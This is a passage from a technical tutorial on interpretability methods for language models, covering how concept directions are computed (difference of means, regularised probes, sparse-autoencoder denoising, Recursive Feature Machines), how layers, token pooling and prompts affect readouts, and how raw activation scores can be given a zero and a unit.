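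Squared error has a drawback for measuring degree. Every worried text has a target of +1, so squared error penalizes a severely worried message that scores 3 as much as one that scores −1. Ridge training therefore discourages high scores for extreme cases, whereas logistic loss barely penalizes them.

### Why the output has no unit of its own

Activations often have more coordinates than there are labelled texts. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, a linear probe can nearly always reproduce the labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random. Perfect accuracy on the training texts is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept. If the worried texts happen to mention trains a little more often, the probe may also use the mentions of trains.

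Perfect separation is common. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a linear classifier with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. In such cases, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights has no finite solution. Doubling a weight vector that separates the texts makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing until training stops.

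With a penalty, the weights stop growing at a length that depends on λ. In the simplest possible case, activations have one coordinate, every worried text has the value 1 and every other text has −1. The results are:

| Penalty strength λ | Weight | Probability for a worried text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

Probes with the same direction can give the same text different logits, depending on the penalty used in training. The same logit from two probes, such as 3, may therefore stand for very different activations, and a probability of 97% can reflect the choice of penalty as much as the strength of the evidence. Dividing the probe's weight vector w by its length removes this effect. The score is then a projection in the units of the activations, like the score from a difference of means, but those units still differ between layers and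 models.

### Choosing the penalty

RAPTOR is a procedure for choosing λ. It first standardises each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty applies equally to all coordinates. It then fits a logistic probe with each of 100 values of λ, keeps the value whose probe is most accurate on separate validation texts, and refits the probe on the training and validation texts together. Finally, it divides each weight by the coordinate's standard deviation to return to the original units, and scales the weight vector to length 1.

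Dividing by the standard deviation twice is the same as dividing by the variance. So with a very strong penalty, RAPTOR would give almost the same direction as the variance-corrected difference of means that Martorell and Bianchi used. The only difference is that RAPTOR's variances also include the gap between the two groups.

Gao and colleagues wanted directions that were stable as well as accurate, meaning that slightly different training texts should give nearly the same direction. Their theory divides a trained direction into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length e at right angles to it, which comes from accidents of the sample. The cosine similarity with the true direction is

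a / √(a² + e²)

and the similarity between two probes trained on separate samples is roughly the square of that. If a is 3 and e is 1, each probe has a similarity of 0.95 with the truth, and the two probes have a similarity of 0.90 with each other. If a and e are equal, the figures are 0.71 and 0.50.

In Gao and colleagues' theoretical model, accuracy and stability both depend on the ratio of a to e, so the penalty that gives the best accuracy also gives the most stable direction. They nevertheless describe the penalty as a way to trade accuracy against stability. The model assumes uncorrelated coordinates, and a trade-off can appear when coordinates are correlated, as in the ridge example. A strong penalty then gives a stable direction that ignores useful correlations, while a weak penalty uses correlations that may be poorly estimated from the sample.

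The table compares RAPTOR with Gaussian Concept Subspace, which estimates a distribution of directions instead of one, and with xRFM, a version of the Recursive Feature Machine explained below. Accuracy is for each method's best layer, averaged over seven models and six datasets. Similarity measures how stable the direction is. Each method was refitted 20 times, each time without a random fifth of the training texts, and the table gives the average similarity between the refitted directions over all layers and six combinations of model and dataset.

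| Method | Accuracy | Similarity between refits |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 87.4% | 0.92 |
| xRFM | 87.1% | 0.80 |
| Gaussian Concept Subspace | 85.4% | 0.97 |

The most stable method was also the least accurate, which is consistent with a trade-off between stability and accuracy. But the experiment compared different methods, and RAPTOR selected its penalty again for each refit, so the results don't show how stability changes with the penalty. The similarities are also higher than they would be for probes trained on independent samples, because any two of the reduced training sets share about 80% of their texts.

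Probe directions need to be stable because two research groups that trained probes on different samples would otherwise rank the same messages differently. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two probes' scores would equal the cosine similarity of their directions. Two probes with a similarity of 0.80 could then often disagree about which of two messages expresses more worry.

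### Removing noise with sparse autoencoders

Another way to keep incidental properties of the example texts out of a direction is to clean the activations first with a sparse autoencoder. This network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. The amount of each direction is called a latent, and most latents are zero for any one text. Researchers hope each latent represents a single recognisable property.

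In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged each autoencoder latent over texts with a concept and over texts without it. They kept the latents whose two averages differed most, set the rest to zero, and rebuilt the activations. They then computed a difference of means or trained a probe on the rebuilt activations as usual. For Llama-3.1-8B, they kept between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072 latents.

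Zhao and colleagues judged the directions by steering, using 50 prompts for each of six behaviours. The success rate was the increase in the share of outputs that showed the desired behaviour. With the best number of latents for each behaviour, cleaning raised the success rate of the difference of means for five of the six, for example from 14% to 22% for survival instinct. It raised the trained probe's success rate for four behaviours, but for coordination with other AIs the rate fell from 24% to 12% even with the best number of latents. These gains are weak evidence, because a single prompt changes the rate by two percentage points and the best result was picked from four settings. They also did not test whether cleaning makes scores more accurate.

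The method can't be expected to remove confounds. It keeps whatever differs most between the two groups, including differences such as length.

### Recursive Feature Machines

A Recursive Feature Machine starts with a predictor that needn't be linear and extracts directions from it. It trains the predictor on labelled activations and computes the gradient at each one: a vector g that records how quickly the prediction changes with each coordinate. It then averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

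M = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ

The average gradient outer product, M, is a matrix that shows which coordinates and combinations of coordinates matter most to the prediction. The method reweights the activations with M, retrains the predictor, and repeats. The concept vectors are the top eigenvectors of the final M, the directions along which the prediction changes most.

For a linear predictor, every gradient is w, so M is wwᵀ and its top eigenvector points along w, the same direction the probe gives. For a nonlinear predictor, the gradients vary. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) give a matrix with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction the two gradients share, and the next is (0, 1), the direction in which they differ.

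M loses the sign of the gradients because g and −g have the same outer product. Hazenoot and colleagues therefore reverse any eigenvector whose scores correlate negatively with the labels. This works if the prediction mostly rises along the eigenvector. If it rises for some texts and falls for others, the direction can strongly affect the prediction even though projecting onto it doesn't rank texts by how strongly the concept is present.

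### Does training improve detection?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without, and about 72 test texts. To make the test harder, some test texts used a related word in a different sense. The average AUROC was 0.942 for the difference of means, 0.940 for a linear probe and 0.938 for ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. None of these differences was statistically significant.

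The averages combine results that differ by layer. In the larger model, the probe scored higher than the difference of means at layer 31 (0.942 to 0.921) but lower at layer 20 (0.933 to 0.955). Sparse autoencoders did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.695, when Wu and colleagues used the latent whose written description matched the concept. Using training labels to choose the latent raised this to 0.917, so a large part of the problem was finding the right latent.

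A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. AxBench's concepts tend to be tied to particular words and phrases, which leaves little room to measure the benefit of a better direction. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts with the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it, so a direction could separate the two groups partly by style. The traps, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, only partly control for this.

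The methods ranked differently on steering, where the difference of means scored 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2 and the probe scored 0.098. This fits the distinction between patterns and filters.

Later results suggest that the tie on AxBench depends on the concepts and the test texts. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found that trained probes barely beat the difference of means on easy concepts but clearly beat it on hard ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two methods on medical question answering in four models, using the same training data and layers. They were nearly equal in every writing style except "note", where the difference of means had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.070 on average. A trained probe can rely on patterns in its training texts that disappear when the style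 changes.

### The ESG study

Hazenoot and colleagues tested probes and Recursive Feature Machines on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B, using human-written English sentences from company reports and news articles. They had 2,000 sentences for each of the environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics, and three experts judged whether each sentence concerned its topic. Some sentences were included because they contained a keyword such as "green", which might refer to a traffic light.

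Hazenoot and colleagues trained a ridge probe on every layer except the earliest, which gave each sentence between 31 and 59 scores depending on the model. They then trained a logistic regression to combine the scores, a method called stacking. A ridge probe's scores are more accurate on its training sentences than on new ones, so a logistic regression trained on those scores would give them too much weight. To prevent this, the researchers trained the logistic regression only on scores for sentences that the ridge probe wasn't trained on.

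The probes were more accurate than the first Recursive Feature Machine vector in all twelve combinations of model and topic when both methods were trained on the same 1,000 sentences and tested on the same 500. The lead averaged 4.3 percentage points and ranged from 0.6 points, or three sentences, to 9.2. It was statistically significant in five of the twelve comparisons after correction for multiple testing. Averaging the top five vectors usually made the Recursive Feature Machine less accurate.

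In cross-validation over all 2,000 sentences, the best probe reached 95.1% accuracy on environmental sentences, 92.2% on social and 86.4% on governance. These results were 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points below those of language models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each topic. The governance result looks weaker still because a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs reached 85.6%, and answering "no" every time would be right for 73% of the governance sentences.

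The lead over Recursive Feature Machines may come more from how the study combined layers than from the directions themselves. The stacked probe learned how much weight to give each layer, whereas the Recursive Feature Machine score was a simple average of cosine similarities across layers. The probes could also use the best of three ways of pooling tokens, while the vectors always used the last token. The two methods were nearly equally accurate in the RAPTOR comparison, where both used one layer at a time.

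### How many labels, and which prompt?

The stacked probes' average accuracy across the twelve combinations was 86.3% with 100 training labels, 88.4% with 250 and 90.4% with 1,000. Even with 100 labels, they matched or beat the first Recursive Feature Machine vector trained on 1,000 in seven combinations, and with 250 they did so in nine. Extra labels raised accuracy only from 93.2% to 94.2% on environmental sentences with Gemma, but from 79.5% to 87.6% on governance with Llama.

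The results also depended on the prompt around each sentence, which Hazenoot and colleagues call a wrapper. Their seven wrappers for governance ranged from the sentence alone to a definition of governance followed by a question about whether the sentence discusses it. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst wrappers.

| Model | Recursive Feature Machine, first vector | Probe, last token | Probe, mean over tokens |
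|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Wrappers with a definition mostly did better than the bare sentence or a short question. The last token is probably most sensitive because it comes at the end of the wrapper, just before the model answers, so a readout there may partly reflect the upcoming answer as well as the sentence's content. The choice of wrapper doesn't explain the probe's lead, because the last-token probe beat the first vector in 20 of 21 comparisons where both used the same wrapper.

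Small changes in wording usually mattered less than leaving out the definition. Replacing the ending "Answer:" with "Reason step-by-step. Final answer:" changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points on the two smaller models, but by up to 5.6 points for the concept vectors on Gemma. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same wrapper.

### When a difference of means is enough

A plain difference of means is a reasonable choice if the concept is easy to detect, if there are only a few dozen labelled texts, or if the texts to be scored differ in style from the labelled ones. It has no penalty to tune, and it is usually the better starting point if the same direction must also steer the model. If a few coordinates have very large variances, dividing by the variances corrects for this without training a probe.

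A trained probe is more likely to be worth the extra work when the concept is hard, there are at least a few hundred labels, and the new texts resemble the training texts. Both methods use the same activations, so researchers can fit both and compare them on texts that weren't used to fit either one, preferably including some in a different style. To compare how well the methods measure degree, researchers also need texts with graded ratings.

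## Choosing the layer, the token position and the way scores are pooled

A model produces an activation for every token of a text at every layer, so a readout needs a rule for choosing the layer and tokens and for combining the token scores into one number. Different rules measure different properties of the same text, and the choice of rule can matter more than how the direction was computed.

### Last token, mean and maximum

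Last-token reading uses only the activation at the final token, since no earlier activation can contain information from the whole text. The score may also reflect what the model is about to write.

Mean pooling averages over the tokens, so it measures the concept's typical level in a passage. Because projection is linear, averaging the activations and then projecting gives the same score as projecting each token and then averaging. Max pooling keeps only the highest token score, so it measures the concept's peak level in the passage.

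Suppose a worry direction gives these scores to the ten tokens of "The train stopped and I was worried for a moment":

| The | train | stopped | and | I | was | worried | for | a | moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The scores add up to 9, so the mean is only 0.9, while the maximum is 5.0 and the last token gives 1.0. Suppose that every token of a second message, "I keep wondering whether she got home safely last night", scores between 1.2 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.5. The second message scores higher with mean pooling, but the first scores far higher with max pooling. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first message has a brief spike of worry and the second has a steady low level of it.

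The two methods also respond differently to length. Adding a paragraph about the weather lowers the mean but can't lower the maximum. The maximum tends to rise with length even if the text expresses no worry. If the scores of irrelevant tokens scattered independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10 would average about 1.5 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Max-pooled scores are therefore hard to compare between a short message and a long report.

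Some methods fall between the two. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried several on Llama-3.3-70B. Softmax pooling is an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight. If each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, the message about the train gets a score of 4.6. Another method averages the scores in a sliding window, 40 tokens long in their case, and keeps the highest average, so one odd token can't determine the result. Attention pooling learns from the training texts how much weight to give each token.

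"Max pooling" can also mean taking the highest value of each coordinate across the tokens and then applying the probe to the result, as Hazenoot and colleagues do. Suppose two tokens have activations (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The tokens score 3 and 4, so the highest token score is 4. Taking the maximum of each coordinate first gives (5, 5), which scores 7, although no token in the text has that activation.

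### Which pooling works best

In the ESG study, the most accurate probe for environmental sentences used the last token, while the most accurate probes for social and governance sentences used max pooling. The best environmental result came from Qwen-3-8B, with 95.1% for the last token, 95.0% for max pooling and 94.2% for the mean. The difference between the last token and max pooling is about two sentences in 2,000, and max pooling was slightly ahead with two of the other three models. On social sentences, max pooling was the most accurate with all four models, beating the last token by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. On governance sentences, the best probe used max pooling with Llama-3.1-8B and reached 86.4%, compared with 86.0% for the same model's last token.

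Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the environmental task is easy enough that the last token is a sufficient summary, while the harder topics depend on a few strong signals that max pooling preserves. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the methods have little room to differ on single sentences.

Pooling methods differ more on longer texts. McKenzie and colleagues compared them for detecting conversations in which the model's actions could have serious consequences. Mean, softmax and attention pooling did best across their datasets, and using only the last token did consistently poorly. Max pooling nearly matched the best methods on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words in those dialogues reveal the stakes.

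*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tested how well activations identify which of 201 mathematical concepts a text of up to 200 words is about. Across four models, the mean activation over all tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 over most layers, while the last token's activation gave only 0.72 to 0.79. But much of this advantage comes from vocabulary, since averaging the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, already gave 0.90 to 0.91. A mean-pooled readout can therefore perform well mainly because texts about the same concept share words.

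Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the effect of fitting a direction at one token position and scoring at others. They fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment to last-token activations in three models, then scored every token and kept the maximum. AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. Activations in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread from those at the end, so a direction fitted at the end may not separate them well. Mean pooling, with refitted directions, was about as good as using the last token for sentiment and slightly worse for truthfulness. They didn't try max pooling with directions fitted to all the tokens, which might do better.

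### Which tokens to include

Pooling over a whole prompt can include tokens unrelated to the concept. Chat templates, for example, add fixed markers to show who is speaking. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that such markers made up 53% of the tokens in one of their training sets. They excluded the markers, which were identical in texts with and without the concept and therefore diluted the average.

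Other tokens reveal the label. In a study of deception, Bajwa and Poesio paired identical statements by an assistant whose system prompt described it as either honest or deceptive. Pooling over the system prompt would have let a probe succeed by recognising the word "deceptive", so they used only the tokens of the statement itself, which in one example were 7 of 56.

### Reading just before the reply

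One special case of last-token reading is to take the score at the last token before a chat model's reply, which was the colon after "Assistant" in Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts. At that point the model has processed the user's whole message but hasn't started its reply, so the score may indicate what kind of reply is coming.

To find out, they wrote eight prompts in which the user's feeling differed from the feeling they expected in the reply. In one, for example, the user was unconcerned about weeks of sharp chest pains. They measured emotion scores at the full stop ending the user's message and at the colon, and averaged the scores over the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply. Scores in the reply correlated more strongly with scores at the colon (0.87) than with scores at the full stop (0.59). The score for "loving" also rose at the colon in every scenario, whatever the user had expressed.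 Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result suggests that a "worry" score at the colon reflects the coming reply more than the user's feelings. Anyone who wants to measure the user's worry should take scores from the user's message.

The score at a single position also depends on the text immediately before it. Martorell and Bianchi scored the token at the start of the assistant's turn after either the real next user message in the conversation or a user message asking the model to rate the length of its previous response. The rating question doesn't mention feelings, but it shifted the emotion scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Scores from this position are therefore comparable only if the preceding messages are of a similar kind.

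### What changes from layer to layer

Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, and later layers represent what the words mean in context. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In early layers, the score at the emotion word was similarly high in both cases. By the late layers, it had fallen to nearly zero for users who said they were not feeling the emotion. They took most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through the model.

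That depth doesn't suit every model. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) replicated emotion vectors in two open models and checked at each layer how closely the main axis of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus-8B, the match was strong about a third of the way through the model and had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42. In Apertus-8B, the match was almost absent in the first half of the model and strong from about layer 21 of 32.

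The exact layer may matter less for plain detection. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in each of their three models. Across the depths from three-eighths of the way up, AUROC for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04.

### The direction rotates with depth

Many layers may detect a concept about equally well, but the concept's direction differs between layers. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) computed a difference of means at every layer of four small models, using two collections, of 400 and 600 social media posts, with and without self-harm content. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model and collection, while those from the first and last thirds of a model averaged only 0.14 to 0.38.

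Small rotations of a concept's direction from layer to layer can add up to a large one. If each layer changed the direction independently, the cosines would multiply, so a cosine similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring layers would fall to 0.35 after ten layers and 0.21 after fifteen.

Directions for concepts other than self-harm also rotate across layers. Henry found an average similarity of 0.285 between the directions at the beginning and end of the range of layers over which a concept takes shape. Gangloff compared mathematical concepts with pseudo-concepts made from random sets of texts. Both had similarities of 0.88 to 0.90 between neighbouring layers, so the drift seems to be a general property of the residual stream. The relations between concepts were much more stable, and two concepts with similar directions at one layer usually had similar directions at the next. Researchers can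 therefore compare concepts within a layer, but not by taking one concept's direction from layer 10 and another's from layer 25. To summarise several layers, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) computes the cosine between two directions at each layer and averages the cosines, because averaging the directions first would mix vectors that are nearly perpendicular.

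The size of the scores varies even more than the direction. In the self-harm study, the average scores of the two groups differed by 3.1 in Llama 3.2-1B on one collection and by 6,767 in Gemma-3-4B on the other. Relative to the spread of scores, the two differences were similar, with a Cohen's d of 1.26 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. The raw differences are so far apart because the two models' activations have very different scales. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, the average variance of a coordinate was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model.

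A direction and its calibration are therefore specific to one layer of one model. A cutoff of 2 that works at layer 20 isn't valid at layer 25, where the direction and the spread of scores may both differ, let alone in another model. Standardising the scores can remove the difference in scale, but it can't make a direction from one layer fit another. Changing the layer, token position or pooling method requires recomputing the direction and calibrating it again.

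### Choosing a layer without flattering the result

Choosing a layer by scoring the test texts at every layer and reporting the best result overstates how well the readout will do on new texts. Results depend partly on luck, because a test set may happen to contain easy or hard examples for a particular layer, and picking the highest result favours layers that got easy examples.

Suppose a model has 30 layers, all with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors were independent, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.84 on average. In practice, the errors are correlated because all the layers process the same texts, so the overestimate is usually smaller. Trying three pooling methods at each layer would increase the overestimate, because the highest score would be picked from 90 results instead of 30.

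Choosing the layer on test data inflates scores by widely varying amounts. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that reporting the peak overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of brain recordings instead of language. The reported peak rose by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the final one only because it was chosen on the test data.

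Which layer is best can also depend on which texts are sampled. Gangloff repeatedly drew a random half of the texts for each concept and looked for the best layer in a 64-layer model. It was layer 24 in 10 of the 30 draws and layer 60 in the other 20, so a claim that a concept is located at layer 60 might not hold for a different sample. The self-harm study chose its best layers using the same held-out posts on which it reported their AUROC, so those figures are probably somewhat too high.

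A separate selection set keeps the choice of layer from inflating the test score. Researchers fit a direction at every layer on the training texts, compare the layers on the selection texts, and score the test texts using only the best layer. That layer's score on the selection texts is still inflated, but its test score is a fair estimate because the test texts played no part in the choice. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the chosen layer did worse on the test set than on the selection set in 9 of 12 models, with the largest drop from 0.275 to 0.236 on the study's correlation measure.

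If labelled texts are scarce, researchers can instead choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way, and Bajwa and Poesio also made their choice without using their evaluation sets. Researchers have to keep related texts in the same set when they divide the data. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, kept all the answers to a question together, because otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of texts that had influenced the choice.

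The same precaution applies to every other setting, including the pooling method, the prompt and the cutoff. Hazenoot and colleagues chose the cutoff for their concept vectors on a selection set. They found that choosing it on the test set would have inflated accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and 3.8 points in the worst case.

A selection set makes the estimate fair, but which layer looks best can depend on the statistic researchers use. For Llama 3.2-3B, on the larger collection of self-harm posts, Cohen's d along the difference of means peaked at layer 14, while the AUROC of a trained probe kept rising until layer 27. Both statistics measure only how well the concept is detected, so choosing a layer for measuring how strongly it is present requires a selection set with graded ratings.

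## Giving the score a zero and a unit

A raw score of 20 can't be interpreted on its own, because its zero and unit come from the model, not the concept. In the equation h = b + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, every activation includes the constant b, and projecting b onto the concept's direction adds the same amount to every score. If that amount is 12, a text with no worry scores about 12. The unit depends on the size of the model's activations, which varied enormously between the models in Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's self-harm study. Researchers can set a zero and a unit without graded labels in several ways, but the resulting scores don't all mean the same thing.

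### Standard deviations from ordinary text

A z-score is the distance between a score and the average of a reference population, counted in standard deviations:

z = (score − reference mean) / reference standard deviation

The reference population is a set of ordinary texts that researchers run through the same readout. If those texts' scores average 12 with a standard deviation of 4, a score of 20 gives z = (20 − 12)/4 = 2. In a second model, where the scores average 300 with a standard deviation of 150, a score of 450 gives z = 1. The score of 20 is therefore more unusual for its model, even though 450 is over twenty times as large.

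Standard deviations also make different parts of one model comparable. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the separate components of a layer's attention mechanism. At each site they found the direction that distinguishes two instructions and used the standard deviation of reference activations along it as the unit. They shifted one head's output by two units each way and measured the response later in the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, each standard deviation of shift at an early head moved the later residual stream by 0.045 standard deviations under one instruction and 0.035 under the other.

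The z-score depends on the reference population. A message with a score of 20 has z = 2 against the ordinary texts above, but only 0.5 against messages to a crisis line that average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Both figures are correct, so a z-score is incomplete without a description of its population. Reference texts that strongly express the concept can also lower the z-score by raising the population's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a tenth of the reference texts come from very worried writers and average 32, the rest average 12, and the standard deviation within each group is 4. The overall mean is then 14 and the standard deviation 7.2, so a score of 20 falls from z = 2 to about 0.8.

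The reference scores must also come from the same layer, pooling method and kind of position as the score being compared with them. If that position is at the start of a reply, the preceding messages must be similar too.

Some researchers fix only the zero. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic measured emotion scores just before the model answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?" It subtracted the scores on simple factual questions, so 0 is the level for those questions. When Anthropic rephrased 90 of the questions about the model's circumstances more positively, sadness fell from 0.014 to 0.007. To judge the size of this drop, Anthropic compared it with the 0.043 gap in sadness between these questions and prompts from mildly distressed users. The drop was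 about a sixth of that gap.

A comparison group can shift from one model to the next. In most of the models, questions about the model's circumstances gave emotion scores similar to those for distressed users, but in Mythos Preview, sadness was clearly higher for distressed users. Either Mythos Preview represented its own circumstances less negatively than the other models did, or it represented users' distress more negatively. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic added a third set of prompts asking for high-effort tasks. In the other models, joy was notably higher on these tasks than on the questions about circumstances, but in Mythos Preview it was about the same on both. This favours the explanation that Mythos Preview represented its own circumstances less negatively.

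### Percentiles

A percentile is the share of reference texts with a lower score. If the scores follow a bell curve, z = 2 is at the 97.7th percentile, but if the shape of the distribution is unknown, up to 20% of reference texts could score at least that high. Scores for a rare concept may well be lopsided, with most texts close together and a few far above them, so a percentile is the safer measure of how unusual a score is. A few extreme reference texts also affect percentiles much less than they affect a standard deviation.

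However, percentiles don't preserve the distances between scores, and they are least informative about the most severe cases. On a bell curve, the 50th and 60th percentiles are 0.25 standard deviations apart, while the 99th and 99.9th are 0.76 apart. Percentiles also can't distinguish between scores above the highest reference score. If the highest of 1,000 reference texts scores 30, new texts with scores of 31 and 60 both rank above all of them.

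A high percentile also doesn't prove that the concept is present. To show where passages expressed an emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues highlighted tokens that scored above the 90th percentile on a large collection of documents. A tenth of the tokens in that collection pass the cutoff, even if hardly any document contains the emotion. If a message's 20 tokens were drawn independently from the collection, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Neighbouring tokens have related scores, so the real chance is lower, but one highlighted token is still weak evidence that the message expresses the emotion.

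### Lengths as units

Cosine similarity uses the length of the text's own activation as its unit, but its values aren't directly comparable across models, because the typical size of a cosine depends on the number of dimensions. Between random vectors with 4,096 entries, cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so a value of 0.1 that looks negligible may be far above chance. Real activations also share the constant b, which can raise or lower all the cosines together.

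Subtracting the average activation first removes b but can create a different error. *Res²CLIP* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in images, uses the difference between each image region and normal examples. The paper explains that for a normal region this difference is close to zero and mostly noise, and that cosine similarity scales that noise up to unit length, which can produce a false alarm. The same can happen with a language model's activations. With a direction of (1, 0), the centred activations (0.03, 0.04) and (3, 4) both have a cosine of 0.6, although their projections are 0.03 and 3.

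*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) measures the intensity of a concept in generated text as the average cosine over its tokens. To compare concepts, layers and models, it steers a model at several strengths, fits a straight line to the resulting intensities, and computes

slope × range of intensities / average distance from the line

using the slope's absolute value. This rates how steadily a concept's intensity follows steering, so it helps in choosing between directions. It doesn't put individual texts on a common scale.

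Another option is to divide every score by the length of a typical activation. This removes the model's overall scale but, unlike cosine similarity, uses the same divisor for every text, so a longer activation still gets a higher score. Researchers mostly use this unit for steering. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the median activation over the tokens of nine sentences. Sofroniew and colleagues use the average length over a large dataset instead. The median is safer if a few tokens have enormous activations. If nine tokens have length 100 and one has length 5,000, the median is 100 and the average is 590.

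The typical length of activations is a poor guide to how much scores ordinarily vary along one direction. Suppose activations had 4,096 coordinates that varied independently around zero with the same standard deviation. Their typical length would be √4,096 = 64 standard deviations. Even a strength of 0.5, which adds a vector half that long, would raise the score by 32 standard deviations and take it far outside the range of any natural text.

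### Anchoring at the contrast groups

The texts that define a direction can also define its scale. Researchers can place 0 at the average score of the texts without the concept and 1 at the average score of the texts with it:

anchored score = (score − average without) / (average with − average without)

If the average score for calm texts, 10, is set to 0 and the average for worried texts, 30, is set to 1, a score of 20 becomes 0.5. That means "half as much worry as the worried examples" only if the score rises linearly with worry. The meaning of 1 also depends on how severe the worry in the examples was, so it is very different for people worried about parcels than for people awaiting scan results. In either case, scores can exceed 1.

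Researchers shouldn't set the anchors with texts that helped to compute the direction, because those texts score too high on it. Gangloff explains that if a concept has 50 texts, each text's own activation makes up a fiftieth of the average, and the dot product of an activation with itself is very large. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new text's score would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but each of the 50 texts would score about 9 on the direction computed from their average. Real coordinates are correlated, which should make the effect smaller. Gangloff avoids it by recomputing the concept's average without the text before scoring that text. The concept's own texts, scored this way, provide a reference level for all the others.

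*The Assistant Axis* used extremes as anchors instead of averages. It recorded three models' activations as they played up to 275 characters. For each main direction of variation, it set the lowest character projection to 0 and the highest to 1. The models' default assistant persona was 0.03 from one end of the first direction, and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the others. This scale is convenient for locating one persona among many, but adding a single more extreme character would change the other scores.

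The table applies all five scales to the two scores from the start of this section. The percentiles are calculated as if the scores followed bell curves. The first text's activation has length 80 in a model where 100 is typical, and the contrast groups average 10 and 30. The second text's activation has length 1,500 in a model where 3,000 is typical, and the contrast groups average 250 and 500.

| Scale | Score of 20 in the first model | Score of 450 in the second model |
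|---|---|---|
| z-score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Percentile | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fraction of typical length | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Anchored score | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first text is more unusual for its model, but the second is closer to the worried examples. Which one has "more worry" depends on the scale, and we can't tell from the activations which scale is right.

### Wilam's calibrated concept profiles

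*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to give such readings a unit, though it measures single neurons rather than directions in the residual stream. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside the computation that follows attention in each layer. Wilam argues that a reading counts as a measurement only if it comes with a description of the inputs, a unit, evidence that the numbers reflect the model's response, and, for comparisons over training, the smallest change it can detect. Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model with 147,456 neurons, and used Python constructs such as the "for" loop as the concepts.

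The first step is to declare the population of prompts. Hand-written prompts fix every surrounding detail arbitrarily, while passages of real code leave the details uncontrolled. Wilam instead listed the factors that surround a construct, including variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring statements. A program then drew each factor at the rate at which it occurs in 253,398 public Python files, and logged every draw. It produced three sets of prompts:

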